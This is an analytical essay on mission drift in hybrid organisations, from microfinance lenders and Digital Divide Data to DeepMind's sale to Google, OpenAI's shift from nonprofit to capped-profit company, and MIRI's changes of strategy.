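Muhammad Yunus, who won the Nobel Peace Prize for his work on microcredit, argued that better-off clients crowd out poorer ones in any credit scheme. Other specialists expected the profit motive to make lenders more efficient and more willing to seek new markets, including among the very poor. Mersland and Strøm (2010), in *Microfinance mission drift?*, tested these claims on 379 lenders in 74 countries, using rating agencies' data for 1998 to 2008. Their main measure was average loan size. Poorer people tend to borrow less, so the average should have risen if lenders were shifting away from them.

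Most of the evidence did not point to mission drift. The average loan was less than $750 after adjustment for local prices, and the median was $332. Older lenders did not make larger loans than younger ones, even though income per person in developing countries almost doubled over the period. Group lending, which lets people borrow without collateral, became more common, as did lending in rural areas, where poverty is concentrated. The only sign of drift was that lenders stated a weaker preference for women borrowers.

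A simple model helps explain how lenders could become more commercial without making larger loans. If one leaves out deposits and the risk of default, a lender's profit on a client is the margin it earns on each dollar lent, multiplied by the size of the loan, minus the cost of serving the client. Rearranging this gives:

average loan = (profit per client + cost per client) ÷ margin

Suppose a lender earns a margin of 20 cents on the dollar and spends $60 a year on each client. It breaks even with an average loan of $300. If its owners want a profit of $20 per client, the average loan must rise to $400, which may exclude the poorest borrowers. But if the lender cuts its costs to $40 per client, it can earn that profit with an average loan of $300.

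The data broadly fitted this account. Lenders made larger loans where they earned more profit per client and where they had higher costs, and costs had the stronger effect. Mersland and Strøm inferred that inefficient lenders were the most susceptible to drift, and that falling costs may have offset the effect of pursuing profit across the industry.

The sample is limited because lenders agree to a rating mainly to attract outside funding, and the agencies usually collected only about four years of data on each, which may be too short a period to show slow drift. The study also did not settle whether nonprofit lenders that became for-profit companies had abandoned the poor, which is the question closest to OpenAI's history, but it cites earlier studies that suggest they had not. Christen (2001) found no drift among Latin American lenders that had become commercial. Fernando (2004) studied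 39 lenders that had changed their legal form and concluded that their finances had improved without their losing sight of their mission.

Other studies disagree about how much lenders must trade off social and financial goals. Cull and colleagues (2007), whose work Mersland and Strøm discuss, studied 124 lenders in 49 countries and found that lenders could pursue financial goals aggressively and stay true to their mission. Paxton and colleagues (2000) had argued that serving the poorest conflicts with financial viability because small loans are expensive to administer for their size. Wry and Zhao (2018), whose work Battilana reports, examined lenders in more than 100 countries and found that the trade-off varied with the cultural context. A worldwide average could therefore show no mission drift even if lenders in some countries had drifted considerably.

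### What loan size misses

Loan size became the usual measure because it is easy to collect, but its connection to poverty is uncertain. Armendáriz and Szafarz, in a chapter of the *Handbook of Microfinance*, assume the connection only "for the sake of argument". The average can rise for harmless reasons. Clients whose businesses do well take larger loans the next time. A lender may also take on better-off clients and use the profit to subsidize poor ones. If a lender with 100 poor borrowers at $200 each adds 50 shopkeepers at $800 each, its average loan doubles to $400, although every poor borrower still has a loan.

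A small loan doesn't prove that the borrower is poor or that the loan helped her. Mersland and Strøm accepted that average loan size has weaknesses as a measure, and suggested measuring the share of clients below a poverty line or the average loan to new customers. Counting only new customers would leave out existing customers who borrow more because they have prospered.

Loan size also doesn't show whether a lender that still serves poor people is charging them more. The lender in the example above could earn its $20 profit without cutting costs or changing the $300 loan if it raised its margin from 20 cents to about 27.

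This gap matters for the dispute over Compartamos, a Mexican microfinance lender that began as a nonprofit and sold shares to the public in 2007. *Mission Drift of large MFIs?* (Schmidt and Ramana, 2010) reports that the nonprofits and private investors behind it earned about $425 million, while Mersland and Strøm put the figure at $450 million. Critics objected that a few people had made a fortune from lending to the poor. Defenders of commercial microfinance replied that profits attract capital and competitors, which lets more poor people borrow. Schmidt and Ramana attributed much of the sceptical press coverage that followed to people who opposed market-driven lenders in general.

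The sellers' profits are a good reason to examine the sale, but they can't settle the dispute. Part of the money went to nonprofits, which could spend it on their own missions. Whether the borrowers were worse off depends on what they would have paid elsewhere and whether competition later lowered prices, and a study of average loan size would not show either.

### A hybrid that kept changing its practices

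Digital Divide Data, a data-entry company founded in Cambodia in 2001, hires disadvantaged people, trains them, helps pay for their education and then helps them find better jobs. In *Bowing Before Dual Gods*, Smith and Besharov (2017) studied its first ten years using interviews, board meetings and more than 3,000 documents. The company repeatedly changed whom it hired, where it opened offices and even how it defined its mission, but it kept both a social mission and a business.

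At first the company gave priority to the people in greatest need, including orphans, people with disabilities and women rescued from sex trafficking. Some recruits could type only about eight words a minute, and managers stayed late to redo their work. In October 2004 a new board member with business experience looked at the accounts and told his colleagues that the company would be bankrupt in less than three months.

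The following March the board spent four hours discussing what the mission meant. It decided that the main goal was a sustainable business, and that the company would create opportunities for disadvantaged people within that business. The company began looking for recruits who were both poor and capable, and stopped opening offices for several years. It also set separate three-year targets for the business and the social mission. When the board reviewed these targets in 2008, the company was covering its operating costs and employed nearly 500 people, but it had made little progress in spreading its model. Board members then pushed to reach more of the people who would benefit most, and the company later opened an office in Kenya.

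The company had redefined its mission in a way that made its finances easier, which a critic in 2005 could reasonably have called drift. That criticism is less convincing now, because the company changed direction again when its social results fell short of targets it had written down three years earlier. Leaders who were only rationalizing a move towards profit would have had little reason to set a target that could expose them.

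Smith and Besharov attribute this partly to *guardrails*, which are structures, experienced people and outside relationships that each protect either the business or the social mission. Because of them, someone had the information and standing to object when one purpose began to dominate. The company kept separate financial statements for the business and the social mission, and appointed a full-time director for the social mission. Its board included people from business and from nonprofits. In 2008 the Skoll Foundation gave it $1 million specifically to expand its social impact.

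The leaders' attitude mattered too. They believed that the two purposes conflicted but depended on each other, so they expected to keep arguing about them. They asked one general manager to resign after he repeatedly put efficiency ahead of developing the staff. By 2015 the company had more than $11 million in revenue and had helped 900 employees move into better jobs.

The study can't show how often such arrangements work. Smith and Besharov chose the company partly because it was an unusually revealing example of a hybrid that had lasted, and one of them was a friend of its founder. Other hybrids may have had similar guardrails and failed. Ramus and Vaccaro's *Stakeholders matter* provides some support. It compares two Italian social enterprises and finds that consulting the people an enterprise affects, combined with formal accounts of its social results, can help it recover values it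 has abandoned.

### Boards that split

A board can protect both purposes only if it includes people who understand each. Battilana, Pache and Lemmel-Hay, also in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, therefore recommend that hybrids appoint some directors with experience in social work or public service and others with business experience. But they found in research across several sectors that such boards often split into social and commercial factions, and they cite OpenAI's November 2023 crisis as an example of the conflict that can follow.

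The researchers found that the chair can do much to prevent this. At IDEES, a French temporary-work company for people who struggle to find jobs, Pierre Choux met directors individually between meetings and explained each group's views to the other. The directors had dinner together after meetings, and senior managers regularly presented their projects to the board. The researchers advise boards to review social and commercial results at every meeting and to visit the people they are meant to help.

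This is sensible advice for directors who misunderstand each other, but it is less useful when they understand each other and one side has to lose, for example over whether to delay a profitable product. The outcome then depends on who has the votes and whether they have a personal stake in the decision. A management scholar writing for Tufts University's Digital Planet explains that directors of American nonprofits have duties to serve the organization's mission, decide carefully, and deal with conflicts of interest. Directors who earn their salaries from the business may find it hard to judge when its growth has become a threat to the mission.

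Harmony is also a poor measure of a board's success, since one faction may simply have given up. Comparing the results of organizations with different board structures is more informative. In a student thesis covering more than 600 microfinance lenders in 90 countries, Rosales found that lenders whose boards had a committee on social performance made smaller loans and reached more borrowers, including more women. The committee may not have caused the difference, because lenders that already cared about the poor may have been more likely to create one.

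### How far the comparison with AI developers goes

Much of this applies to a safety-motivated company that builds AI. It employs people who joined to reduce a danger alongside people who joined to build and sell products, much as BancoSol employed social workers and bankers. It can count its revenue every day, but its accounts don't show a catastrophe it helped to prevent. If its leaders believe commercial success serves safety, they have the same trouble as the integrated lender in distinguishing growth from progress on the mission. Separate safety targets, written down in advance and reviewed by people who can act on them, would be as useful to this company as separate social targets were to Digital Divide Data.

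A $1 million grant gave the Skoll Foundation a real say in the future of Digital Divide Data, but no charitable funder could give a frontier AI developer enough money to counterbalance its investors. Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI by late 2023, while Coefficient Giving spent roughly $400 million on AI safety in 2025, about 3 per cent as much. Most of the hybrids that researchers have studied never had to satisfy investors on this scale, so their survival is weak evidence that an AI company can resist pressure from its investors.

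AI developers also have much less time to correct a mistake. Digital Divide Data took about four years to discover that it had put too much weight on its social mission, and about another four to discover that it had neglected part of that mission. A frontier developer may release several generations of models in that time.

The guardrails worked because the company could survive going too far. It tested ideas cheaply, for example by renting temporary space before opening an office in a second Cambodian city, and it could abandon whatever failed. A lender that has neglected the poor can start lending to them again, even if some of the harm remains. Digital Planet points out in its analysis that there is no known "off switch" for powerful AI once a company has released it. If the worst outcome is irreversible, a check that responds only after the company has gone too far comes too late, so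 the review has to happen before release and someone has to be able to block the release.

AI safety is also meant to benefit far more people than an AI company's customers, including people who never use its products and people not yet born. In this respect the company resembles a differentiated hybrid such as Mobile School, whose consulting business, Streetwize, funds services for children on the streets. Streetwize's consulting doesn't endanger those children, but an AI developer's product may endanger the people its mission is meant to protect. The intended beneficiaries cannot take their business elsewhere, and they have no vote on the board. The scholar writing for Digital Planet believes that even a board that kept OpenAI to its mission would not be enough, because huge for-profit corporations dominate the technology industry, and argues that the stakes call for strong regulation.

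## DeepMind and OpenAI from 2010 to 2019, founded to keep AI in safe hands

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Legg had worried about its dangers for years. In a 2011 interview he ranked AI as the greatest risk of the century, with an engineered pathogen close behind. The founders wanted careful people to build AGI first, but they needed costly researchers and computers long before they would have anything to sell. OpenAI's founders started five years later with much the same worry and soon had the same funding problem. DeepMind's founders sold their company to Google, while OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit, had added a for-profit company by 2019.

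### DeepMind's one owner

According to Singh's *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (2021), Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for more than $500 million. As part of the deal, Google agreed to set up an ethics board to oversee the technology.

The sale freed DeepMind from having to raise money. Andrej Karpathy, then head of AI at Tesla, estimated in a January 2018 email that DeepMind had spent about $250 million in 2016, not counting computing. Google's parent company, Alphabet, could cover that amount with little more than 1 per cent of its profit that year, which was about $20 billion. The email is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of messages made public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

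DeepMind could therefore spend years on research that earned no money, without having to please donors or find customers. But nearly all its money came from Google, so its funding scored close to 1, the maximum, on the Herfindahl index of concentration. It also depended on Google for computing power. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote in July 2017 that DeepMind had rented 5,000 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that train AI models, from Google Brain, another Google research group. He added that Brain's own experiments apparently used up DeepMind's quotas. Sutskever was a competitor repeating hearsay, but a laboratory that gets its equipment from its owner usually has to compete for it with the owner's other projects.

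The ethics board was supposed to protect the founders' purpose, but it was a weak check on Google, which appointed its members and never publicly named them. Outsiders could not tell whether the board had ever refused anything or even had the power to.

DeepMind's managers then spent years negotiating with Google for more independence. They suggested a partial spin-off or a legal structure that nonprofit groups use, because they thought no single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. Google called off the talks in April 2021, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Singh summarizes. Neither idea made financial sense for Google, which had paid for DeepMind and was still covering its losses. Instead, an ethics board staffed mostly by Google executives would review DeepMind's work.

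DeepMind's founders had the most bargaining power before the sale to Google, when they could still refuse it. Afterwards they could threaten to resign, but Google would have kept the company. Google had little reason to give up that advantage, as Casciaro and Piskorski's study of mergers would predict.

Google could also change its own promises. In 2018 it pledged not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. Nolan (2026) reports in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* that Google dropped the pledge in February 2025, and in April 2026 agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. More than 580 employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, signed a letter urging Google to reconsider. In August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive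 and became chairman. Google did not appoint a new chief executive for DeepMind, and the new head of daily operations reports to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive. Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that the laboratory was losing some of its independence. A Google spokesperson replied that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and autonomy in research, and it may well do so, but Google could withdraw both.

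It is harder to say whether Google's ownership made DeepMind's AI less safe. For most of the 2010s Google earned its money from other businesses, which may have spared DeepMind the commercial pressure that an independent company would have faced.

### A counterweight to Google

After Google bought DeepMind, the people who would later found OpenAI expected Google to be their adversary. In May 2015 Sam Altman, then president of the startup investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought someone other than Google should do it first. He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit.

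The emails are a partial record. OpenAI and Musk were opponents in court when most of them came out, many passages are blacked out, and the founders also talked by phone and in person. The emails are still unusually good evidence, because the founders wrote them before they knew how things would turn out.

To guard against greed, Altman first planned to give researchers shares in startups that Y Combinator backed, so they could become rich, but not from anything they built at OpenAI. A researcher with doubts about releasing a system would then lose no money by speaking up. In November 2015 Altman also planned bylaws requiring the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might endanger humanity.

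Musk doubted the nonprofit structure from the start and suggested an ordinary company with a nonprofit beside it. He also thought the planned funding was too small. He wrote that $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending, so OpenAI should announce a $1 billion commitment, and he would cover whatever others did not provide. He also largely drafted the mission, according to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman*. OpenAI opened in December 2015 as a charity that could work for humanity because it owed nobody a financial return.

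On the day OpenAI launched, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to the whole team, so the next day OpenAI raised each founding member's salary by $100,000. Two months later Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

OpenAI's founders mostly feared that Hassabis or Google would control AGI alone. Their published emails offer little evidence that DeepMind was careless about safety, and readers who discussed the emails online could not work out why Hassabis in particular alarmed the founders so much. One safety-motivated organization expected another to be its adversary. DeepMind's founders could have described themselves the same way OpenAI's did, as people who understood the danger and therefore should build AGI first.

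The emails also show that OpenAI's leaders had planned for its later retreat from publishing before they had anything to sell. In January 2016 a correspondent warned Musk that giving AI research away might increase the danger. Sutskever replied that OpenAI would share less as it got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment. Musk answered "Yup". People who joined or donated because of the openness might have wanted to know that recruitment was one reason for it.

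### The price of computing

OpenAI's founders had budgeted for talent. In February 2016 Sutskever wrote that nobody could build AI yet because the key ideas were missing, and that such ideas come from top people. He considered large computer clusters helpful but less important. If he was right, a charity that paid well could compete with Google.

By June 2017 he had changed his mind. He explained that a big cluster had once been useful mainly for running many experiments at once. It could not speed up a single large experiment, so a university laboratory could keep up with Google on the experiments that mattered. New methods had since let hundreds of processors work together on one experiment, a hundred times bigger than a single machine could run in a similar time. The smallest cluster on which a laboratory could compete was now 10 to 100 times larger than before.

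OpenAI had learned this from its own work on Dota 2, a video game in which teams of five fight each other. Each experiment on a simplified version, with one player on each side, already used more than 1,000 processor cores. Sutskever expected the full game to need experiments at least ten times larger.

In July he wrote that OpenAI should go from 600 GPUs to 5,000 as soon as possible, which would cost at most $12 million to buy and $5–6 million to run over the next year. After that, spending on hardware would have to grow exponentially. He thought AGI would ultimately take less than $10 billion in hardware, or up to ten times the funding the founders had announced in 2015. In a timeline it published during the lawsuit, OpenAI (2024) says it realized in early 2017, a few months before these emails, that it would need billions of dollars.

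The bill for the coming year was at most $18 million, which a charity with rich donors could have paid. Donations looked inadequate because of Sutskever's forecast and the goal he tied to it. He wrote that OpenAI needed to have the best AI results each year and secure "an overwhelming hardware advantage". An organization that only wanted to study the safety of other people's systems would have needed much less money.

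Other forecasts in the same email were badly wrong, such as Sutskever's expectation that AI would completely solve robotics within three years. He was right that computing costs would rise but probably underestimated by how much, since Microsoft's investment in OpenAI alone eventually exceeded his upper estimate. OpenAI's own experiments gave real evidence that leading AI research would be very expensive, but that evidence had no bearing on whether another leading laboratory would make the world safer.

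### The alternatives, and why Musk left

The leaders gave up on donations gradually. In July 2017 Greg Brockman, another co-founder, reported that Musk thought the nonprofit had been right early on but might not be any longer. Brockman said he and Sutskever agreed. He outlined a plan for OpenAI to stay a nonprofit until the end of the year, then become a for-profit company making AI and hardware, and eventually a government project. They also considered merging with Cerebras, a startup that designed AI chips. Musk raised China as another adversary, forwarding an article about its AI plans and calling it "maybe another reason to change course".

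The talks about the company broke down over who would control it. Musk wanted to be chief executive and hold between 50 and 60 per cent of the shares. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", but that this would change quickly as the board grew to perhaps sixteen people and his influence fell to about a quarter. In September he had a public benefit corporation registered for the purpose.

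Brockman and Sutskever almost accepted the proposed structure, but on 20 September 2017 they wrote to Musk and Altman that it would give Musk a path to absolute control of AGI, whatever he intended now. They argued that OpenAI existed to prevent an AGI dictatorship, so it should not create a position from which someone could become a dictator. They had doubts about Altman too, and asked why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him when his stated reasons kept changing. They also admitted that they had not pressed the question of control earlier because the prospect of a financial return in two or three years had driven their decisions. They said this when it could cost them the deal, and outsiders who study drift rarely get such direct evidence of it.

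Musk replied that he had had enough. He told the others to either leave and do something on their own or continue OpenAI as a nonprofit, and said he would stop funding it until they firmly committed to stay. OpenAI stresses that Musk himself had wanted a for-profit company, and the emails confirm this. They also show that he told the others to keep OpenAI a nonprofit once he could not have a for-profit on his terms.

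For a while they did. Two days later Shivon Zilis, a liaison between Musk and OpenAI, reported that Brockman and Sutskever believed a determined effort could raise hundreds of millions of dollars in donations. Altman saw a definite path only to tens of millions. Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), disliked the move towards profit and might give substantially more if OpenAI remained a nonprofit. Altman mentioned $100 million, which was 1 per cent of Sutskever's upper estimate for hardware, but Karnofsky had made no firm commitment.

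OpenAI then considered financing computing through an initial coin offering, a sale of digital tokens to the public. Members of its safety team worried about unintended effects. In January 2018, Musk refused to support the idea because he thought it would destroy the organization's credibility, and OpenAI dropped it.

At the end of that month, Karpathy set out OpenAI's remaining options for Musk. He argued that OpenAI was burning cash and could not reach Google's scale on its existing funding. If it kept publishing research without being able to compete, it might even make things worse, because Google could copy every advance and apply it with far more computing power. OpenAI could become a business, but building a product would distract it from research, and investors might push it in the wrong direction. Karpathy preferred to attach OpenAI to Tesla and fund AI research by selling self-driving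 cars. Musk agreed that only Tesla could hope to rival Google, and that even Tesla's chances were small.

Merging with Tesla would have given OpenAI a billion-dollar budget right away, according to OpenAI, but its staff did not want to work at Tesla. The merger would also have put OpenAI under a single owner, like DeepMind, and Brockman and Sutskever had already objected that Tesla had a duty to maximize its shareholders' returns. Musk left the board in February 2018. He had lost the argument over control and did not believe OpenAI could succeed without Tesla's money. That December, he wrote that it needed "billions per year immediately or forget it" and had zero chance of being relevant beside Google and DeepMind unless it changed dramatically.

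Every option in these emails was a way to pay for more computing. Nobody proposed giving up the lead and doing the safety work that $100 million could fund. Brockman came closest to stating a limit in January 2018, when he wrote that OpenAI must try its best to remain a nonprofit and must not "destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race". In the same email, he reported that potential backers had some interest in donating and very strong interest in investing.

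### The promise to stop competing

OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018, two months after Musk left. It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI commits in the Charter to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. The commitment is meant to prevent a race in which both developers might neglect safety for fear of coming second. The two would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

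This is an early if-then commitment, and a demanding one, because OpenAI would have to give up a race it was founded to win. If it worked, the leader would have more time to be careful and a strong team to help. But OpenAI alone would decide whether a rival had met the condition, and each part of the condition is loose enough for OpenAI to decide that the rival hadn't.

Fletcher and Khan (2026) point out in *Pathways to AGI* that nobody agrees on what AGI is. A developer can compare its system with the best human at a task or with an average one, and can require success at all tasks or at most of them. They argue that AI companies' definitions are political instruments that serve the companies' business models. The draft that Altman sent Musk a week before publication referred to economically valuable "creative" work, and the final version omitted the word "creative", which changes which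 systems would qualify.

The odds are no easier to establish. OpenAI would have to estimate a rival's chances from outside, while the rival kept its best models secret. The rival could open its laboratory to prove how close it was, but it would be showing its most valuable work to a company that might keep competing. Suppose OpenAI gives the rival a 55 per cent chance of success within two years and itself 60 per cent. The rival meets the suggested threshold, but it may not succeed before OpenAI, and both companies might believe they are ahead.

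OpenAI must also accept the rival as value-aligned. In 2018 DeepMind was the developer most likely to build AGI first, and seven months before the Charter, OpenAI's leaders had written that they feared Hassabis might create an AGI dictatorship. They were much more likely to trust a laboratory that resembled their own, but it would have to be ahead of them, and OpenAI insists elsewhere in the Charter that it "must be on the cutting edge" because policy and safety advocacy is not enough. Even a rival that met every condition could not have enforced the promise.

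The Charter's promise to step aside may still have had some value. Employees could quote it to their managers, and the board could cite it if it wanted to stop a race. In 2023, OpenAI still described the promise as part of a structure that aligned its incentives with a good outcome, in *Planning for AGI and beyond*. OpenAI's April 2026 principles do not mention stepping aside, according to a news report on index.vn, but the Charter remains on the company's website.

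### A company with a cap on profits

By March 2018 Altman was working on an investment with returns capped at a fixed multiple of the money put in, at that point 50 times. Four or five large companies seemed willing to invest just to get access to the technology. A year later, OpenAI (2019) announced OpenAI LP, a "capped-profit" company controlled by the charity, and most of the staff moved to it. OpenAI explained that the most dramatic AI systems used the most computing, and that it would have to invest billions of dollars in the coming years. A draft that Altman showed Musk gave the reason more bluntly: "We haven't been able to raise that much money as a nonprofit."

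Altman had told Musk in December 2018 that OpenAI had enough money for about two years, even with aggressive growth. Its leaders were acting on a forecast rather than an immediate shortage, as they had in 2017, and they had time to design the new structure carefully.

The charity's board controlled the company. Investors and employees signed agreements that put the company's duty to the Charter ahead of their returns, even if they lost everything. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those directors could not vote on decisions where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict. Altman later told Musk that the board could cancel all the equity if safety required it, and that he owned none. These checks were strong on paper, but they had not yet been tested as they would be in 2023, when the board tried to dismiss Altman.

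The cap itself is simple arithmetic. If investors put in an amount *I* at a cap of *c* times their money, and their stake earns *R*, then:

charity's share = *R* − *c* × *I*, or nothing if *R* is less than *c* × *I*

OpenAI capped first-round investors' returns at 100 times their investment. Investors who put in $1 billion could therefore receive $100 billion before the charity got anything. If their stake earned $150 billion, they would keep $100 billion and the charity would get $50 billion. TechCrunch noted that a $10 million investment would have to return $1 billion before the cap applied.

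OpenAI thought a hundredfold return matched the risk of backing a laboratory with no product, and it expected AGI to create vastly more value than it would owe investors. If AGI earned trillions of dollars, the charity would receive most of them. But until investors reached the cap, they had the same interest in each additional dollar as investors in any other company. OpenAI argued in 2023 that the cap removed the incentive to seek unlimited value and risk releasing something catastrophic. The cap could remove that incentive only for investors who had reached their maximum return or were close to it, and OpenAI would have made many of its riskiest decisions by then.

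OpenAI expected lower caps for later rounds. It negotiated each cap with the investor, according to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, and Altman said in 2021 that the cap was in single digits by then. With a cap of five times the investment, the investors in the example would get $5 billion of the $150 billion, and the charity would get $145 billion.

In 2015 Altman had wanted researchers' wealth to depend on startups other than OpenAI, as a safeguard. The company also replaced this arrangement. From 2019 researchers could earn startup-like equity in OpenAI itself, because it had to compete for staff with companies that paid in valuable shares. This was a good reason, but it meant that a researcher who argued for delaying a product might lose money if the company agreed.

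### Microsoft's first billion

OpenAI had already dealt with Microsoft in September 2016, when Microsoft offered it $60 million of computing over three years for $10 million. OpenAI would also have to evaluate Microsoft's software and "evangelize" it to other developers. Musk wrote that the terms made him nauseous. He preferred spare computing time with no contract, so that either side could leave at any time, but OpenAI's team wanted guaranteed access to the computers. Within days Microsoft dropped the promotional duties and agreed that either side could end the deal at any time. OpenAI could hold out for these terms because it did not yet need much from Microsoft.

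OpenAI was founded as a counterweight to Google, but it had been renting computers from Google. By December 2018 Altman was arranging to move OpenAI's computing to Microsoft.

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. It became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, and the two companies agreed to build supercomputers on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft also became the preferred partner for selling any technology short of AGI (Fortune, 2019). It was not part of the first round, so the cap on returns of 100 times the investment did not apply to it. Brockman saw no conflict with OpenAI's founding philosophy, because OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license its technology and would refuse if a licence went against the mission.

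That was contractually true, but one company now provided money, computing and a route to customers, and OpenAI could not easily replace it. The plan for income had also changed quickly. In March OpenAI had written that it was focusing exclusively on technology instead of commercial products, and that it hoped to work out how to make a return only after creating safe AGI. The draft Altman sent to Musk five days before publication had added that OpenAI was open to licensing in the meantime, but the published version left this out. Four months after publication, licensing was part of the agreement with Microsoft.

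### Would a poor laboratory have mattered?

OpenAI's defence is that without money it would have had no influence, however good its principles. It argues that someone was going to build AGI, that whoever led the work would decide how carefully to do it, and that leading took billions of dollars, which donors would not give. Altman told Musk in 2022 that OpenAI had seen no alternative, given how much capital it needed and its wish to preserve a way of giving AGI to humanity. Karpathy's warning supports part of this argument, since a poor laboratory that publishes its advances may only be helping a rich one. But OpenAI could have solved that problem without raising billions, by no longer publishing its advances.

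Critics reply that the remedy recreated the race OpenAI was founded to prevent. OpenAI raised the money for more than safety research. Testifying to Congress for OpenAI in April 2018, Clark (2018) said that much of its research was about "pushing the frontiers of AI capabilities". The legal scholars Alexandra Andhov and Ian Murray describe a gradual mission drift in a study summarized in the University of Auckland's *OpenAI's evolution examined amid Musk lawsuit*. They find that OpenAI adopted safeguards at each stage, and that a few large funders, commercial relationships and the need for capital put pressure on those safeguards each time.

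Later events give the critics some support. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, Google declared a "code red" to protect its search business, and OpenAI declared its own in late 2025 after Google's models had overtaken it, as Nolan reports. One DeepMind engineer told her that people were working 60-hour weeks because "it is a race". Google might have hurried even without OpenAI, under pressure from Facebook or Chinese developers, and there is no way to test this. But its decision to speed up in 2022 followed a product release by OpenAI, which had promised to help avoid a race.

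Part of the disagreement comes from OpenAI's founding threat model. Altman and Musk feared both that one company would control AGI and that developers would neglect safety in order to win. A strong competitor to Google makes the first outcome less likely and the second more likely. OpenAI can fairly claim to have broken Google's lead, so people who mainly feared a monopoly may think the money was well spent, though those more worried about haste have less reason to agree. In 2021 a group of OpenAI staff left to found Anthropic, which became another competitor.

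## Donor-funded safety groups when the research plan or the funder failed

OpenAI's founders changed course largely because of the cost of computing. Groups that rely on donations and sell nothing have also changed course, so commercial pressure cannot be the whole explanation. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, spent at most $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2025, yet it has given up its main strategy three times since 2000. Other safety groups had to rewrite their plans at short notice in November 2022, when one of their largest funders went bankrupt.

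### MIRI's three reversals

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. They assumed that a more intelligent mind would also be more moral. When Yudkowsky first looked into how to make such an AI friendly, he decided that he had been completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to the problem now called alignment. This account comes from MIRI's own strategy update of January 2024, published about twenty years after these events.

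From about 2006 to 2012, MIRI mostly tried to build communities of people who would take the risks of AI seriously. It then concentrated on the mathematics of how an ideal reasoner would make decisions, and in 2017 it put its main effort into a new program that it kept secret by default. Nearly all modern AI comes from gradient descent, a training method that makes a huge number of small corrections to a network to improve its outputs. Nobody designs the resulting system's reasoning, which is very hard to interpret. MIRI hoped to find another way to build AI that would let people understand a system well enough to align it.

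At the end of 2019, MIRI reported steady progress but disappointing concrete results. A year later, its executive director, Nate Soares, wrote in *2020 Updates and Strategy* that the project had "largely failed". He could not tell whether the researchers had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard or the theory was flawed. The researchers stopped partly because they were working too slowly to finish before somebody built human-level AI by the usual methods.

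Some MIRI staff left afterwards, and its annual spending fell from $7.7 million in 2020 to $5.4 million in 2022. It held no fundraiser that winter because it wanted firmer plans before making its case to donors. Donors had already given it more than $6 million that year, which made waiting easier.

The third reversal came in 2023, after two years of looking for a better research plan. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) explains that the institute had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments might agree to halt frontier AI development for a very long time. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more capable than some of its staff had expected. In a poll that autumn, the median MIRI researcher expected AGI within nine years. Meanwhile, Yudkowsky's article in Time calling for a worldwide moratorium on large training runs was the magazine's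 most visited page for a week. The majority leader opened a forum in the US Senate by asking everyone for their probability of doom.

MIRI therefore put policy and public argument ahead of research. Its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, wrote that policy work seemed very unlikely to save humanity but that every other plan looked worse. If governments would not agree to a halt, he wanted them to at least build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project later. By the end of the year, MIRI (2024) considered an extinction-level catastrophe extremely likely unless governments suspended frontier research.

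In the announcement, one staff member disagreed with the change, arguing that MIRI was best at research and that technical evidence aimed at regulators and the companies' decision-makers would achieve more than philosophical arguments aimed at the public. A reader who disliked the change predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence and would discourage people from doing technical work.

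The five questions for telling revision from drift give mixed answers:

| | About 2003: from speeding AI up to making it safe | 2020: giving up the main research program | 2023–24: policy and public argument first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did MIRI state the condition in advance? | No record of one | No, but it had admitted weak results a year earlier | No, and the options it listed in 2020 were all research |
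| Did the evidence bear on the threat model? | Yes, it overturned the belief that intelligence brings morality | Mostly on the remedy | On both: AI was advancing faster, and the public was more receptive |
| Would MIRI have changed course at a financial cost? | Unknown | Probably, since it shrank | Probably, since its old funders might not have followed |
| Who gained? | The institute kept a purpose | Nobody obvious | Its leaders gained a large audience |
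| Did an equally strong check replace any it removed? | No known check to replace | Secrecy had already left outsiders little to check | The work became public, but its effect is hard to measure |

MIRI handled this fairly well, mainly because it twice published bad news about itself. Unlike the students in Staw's experiment, Yudkowsky and Soares stopped putting their main effort into a failing project they had championed for three years. But the same people then chose what to do next, and closing the institute was not among the options they listed in 2020. If MIRI had written down in 2017 a result that the secret program had to produce by a certain date, donors would have known how long they might be paying for work they could not see.

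It is also hard to say what would count as drift at MIRI. Bourgon describes its goal since 2000 as making the long-term future go well, and writes that MIRI should drop any old belief or strategy that turns out to be wrong. That attitude to evidence is admirable, but a goal that broad is compatible with both speeding up AI and campaigning to stop it.

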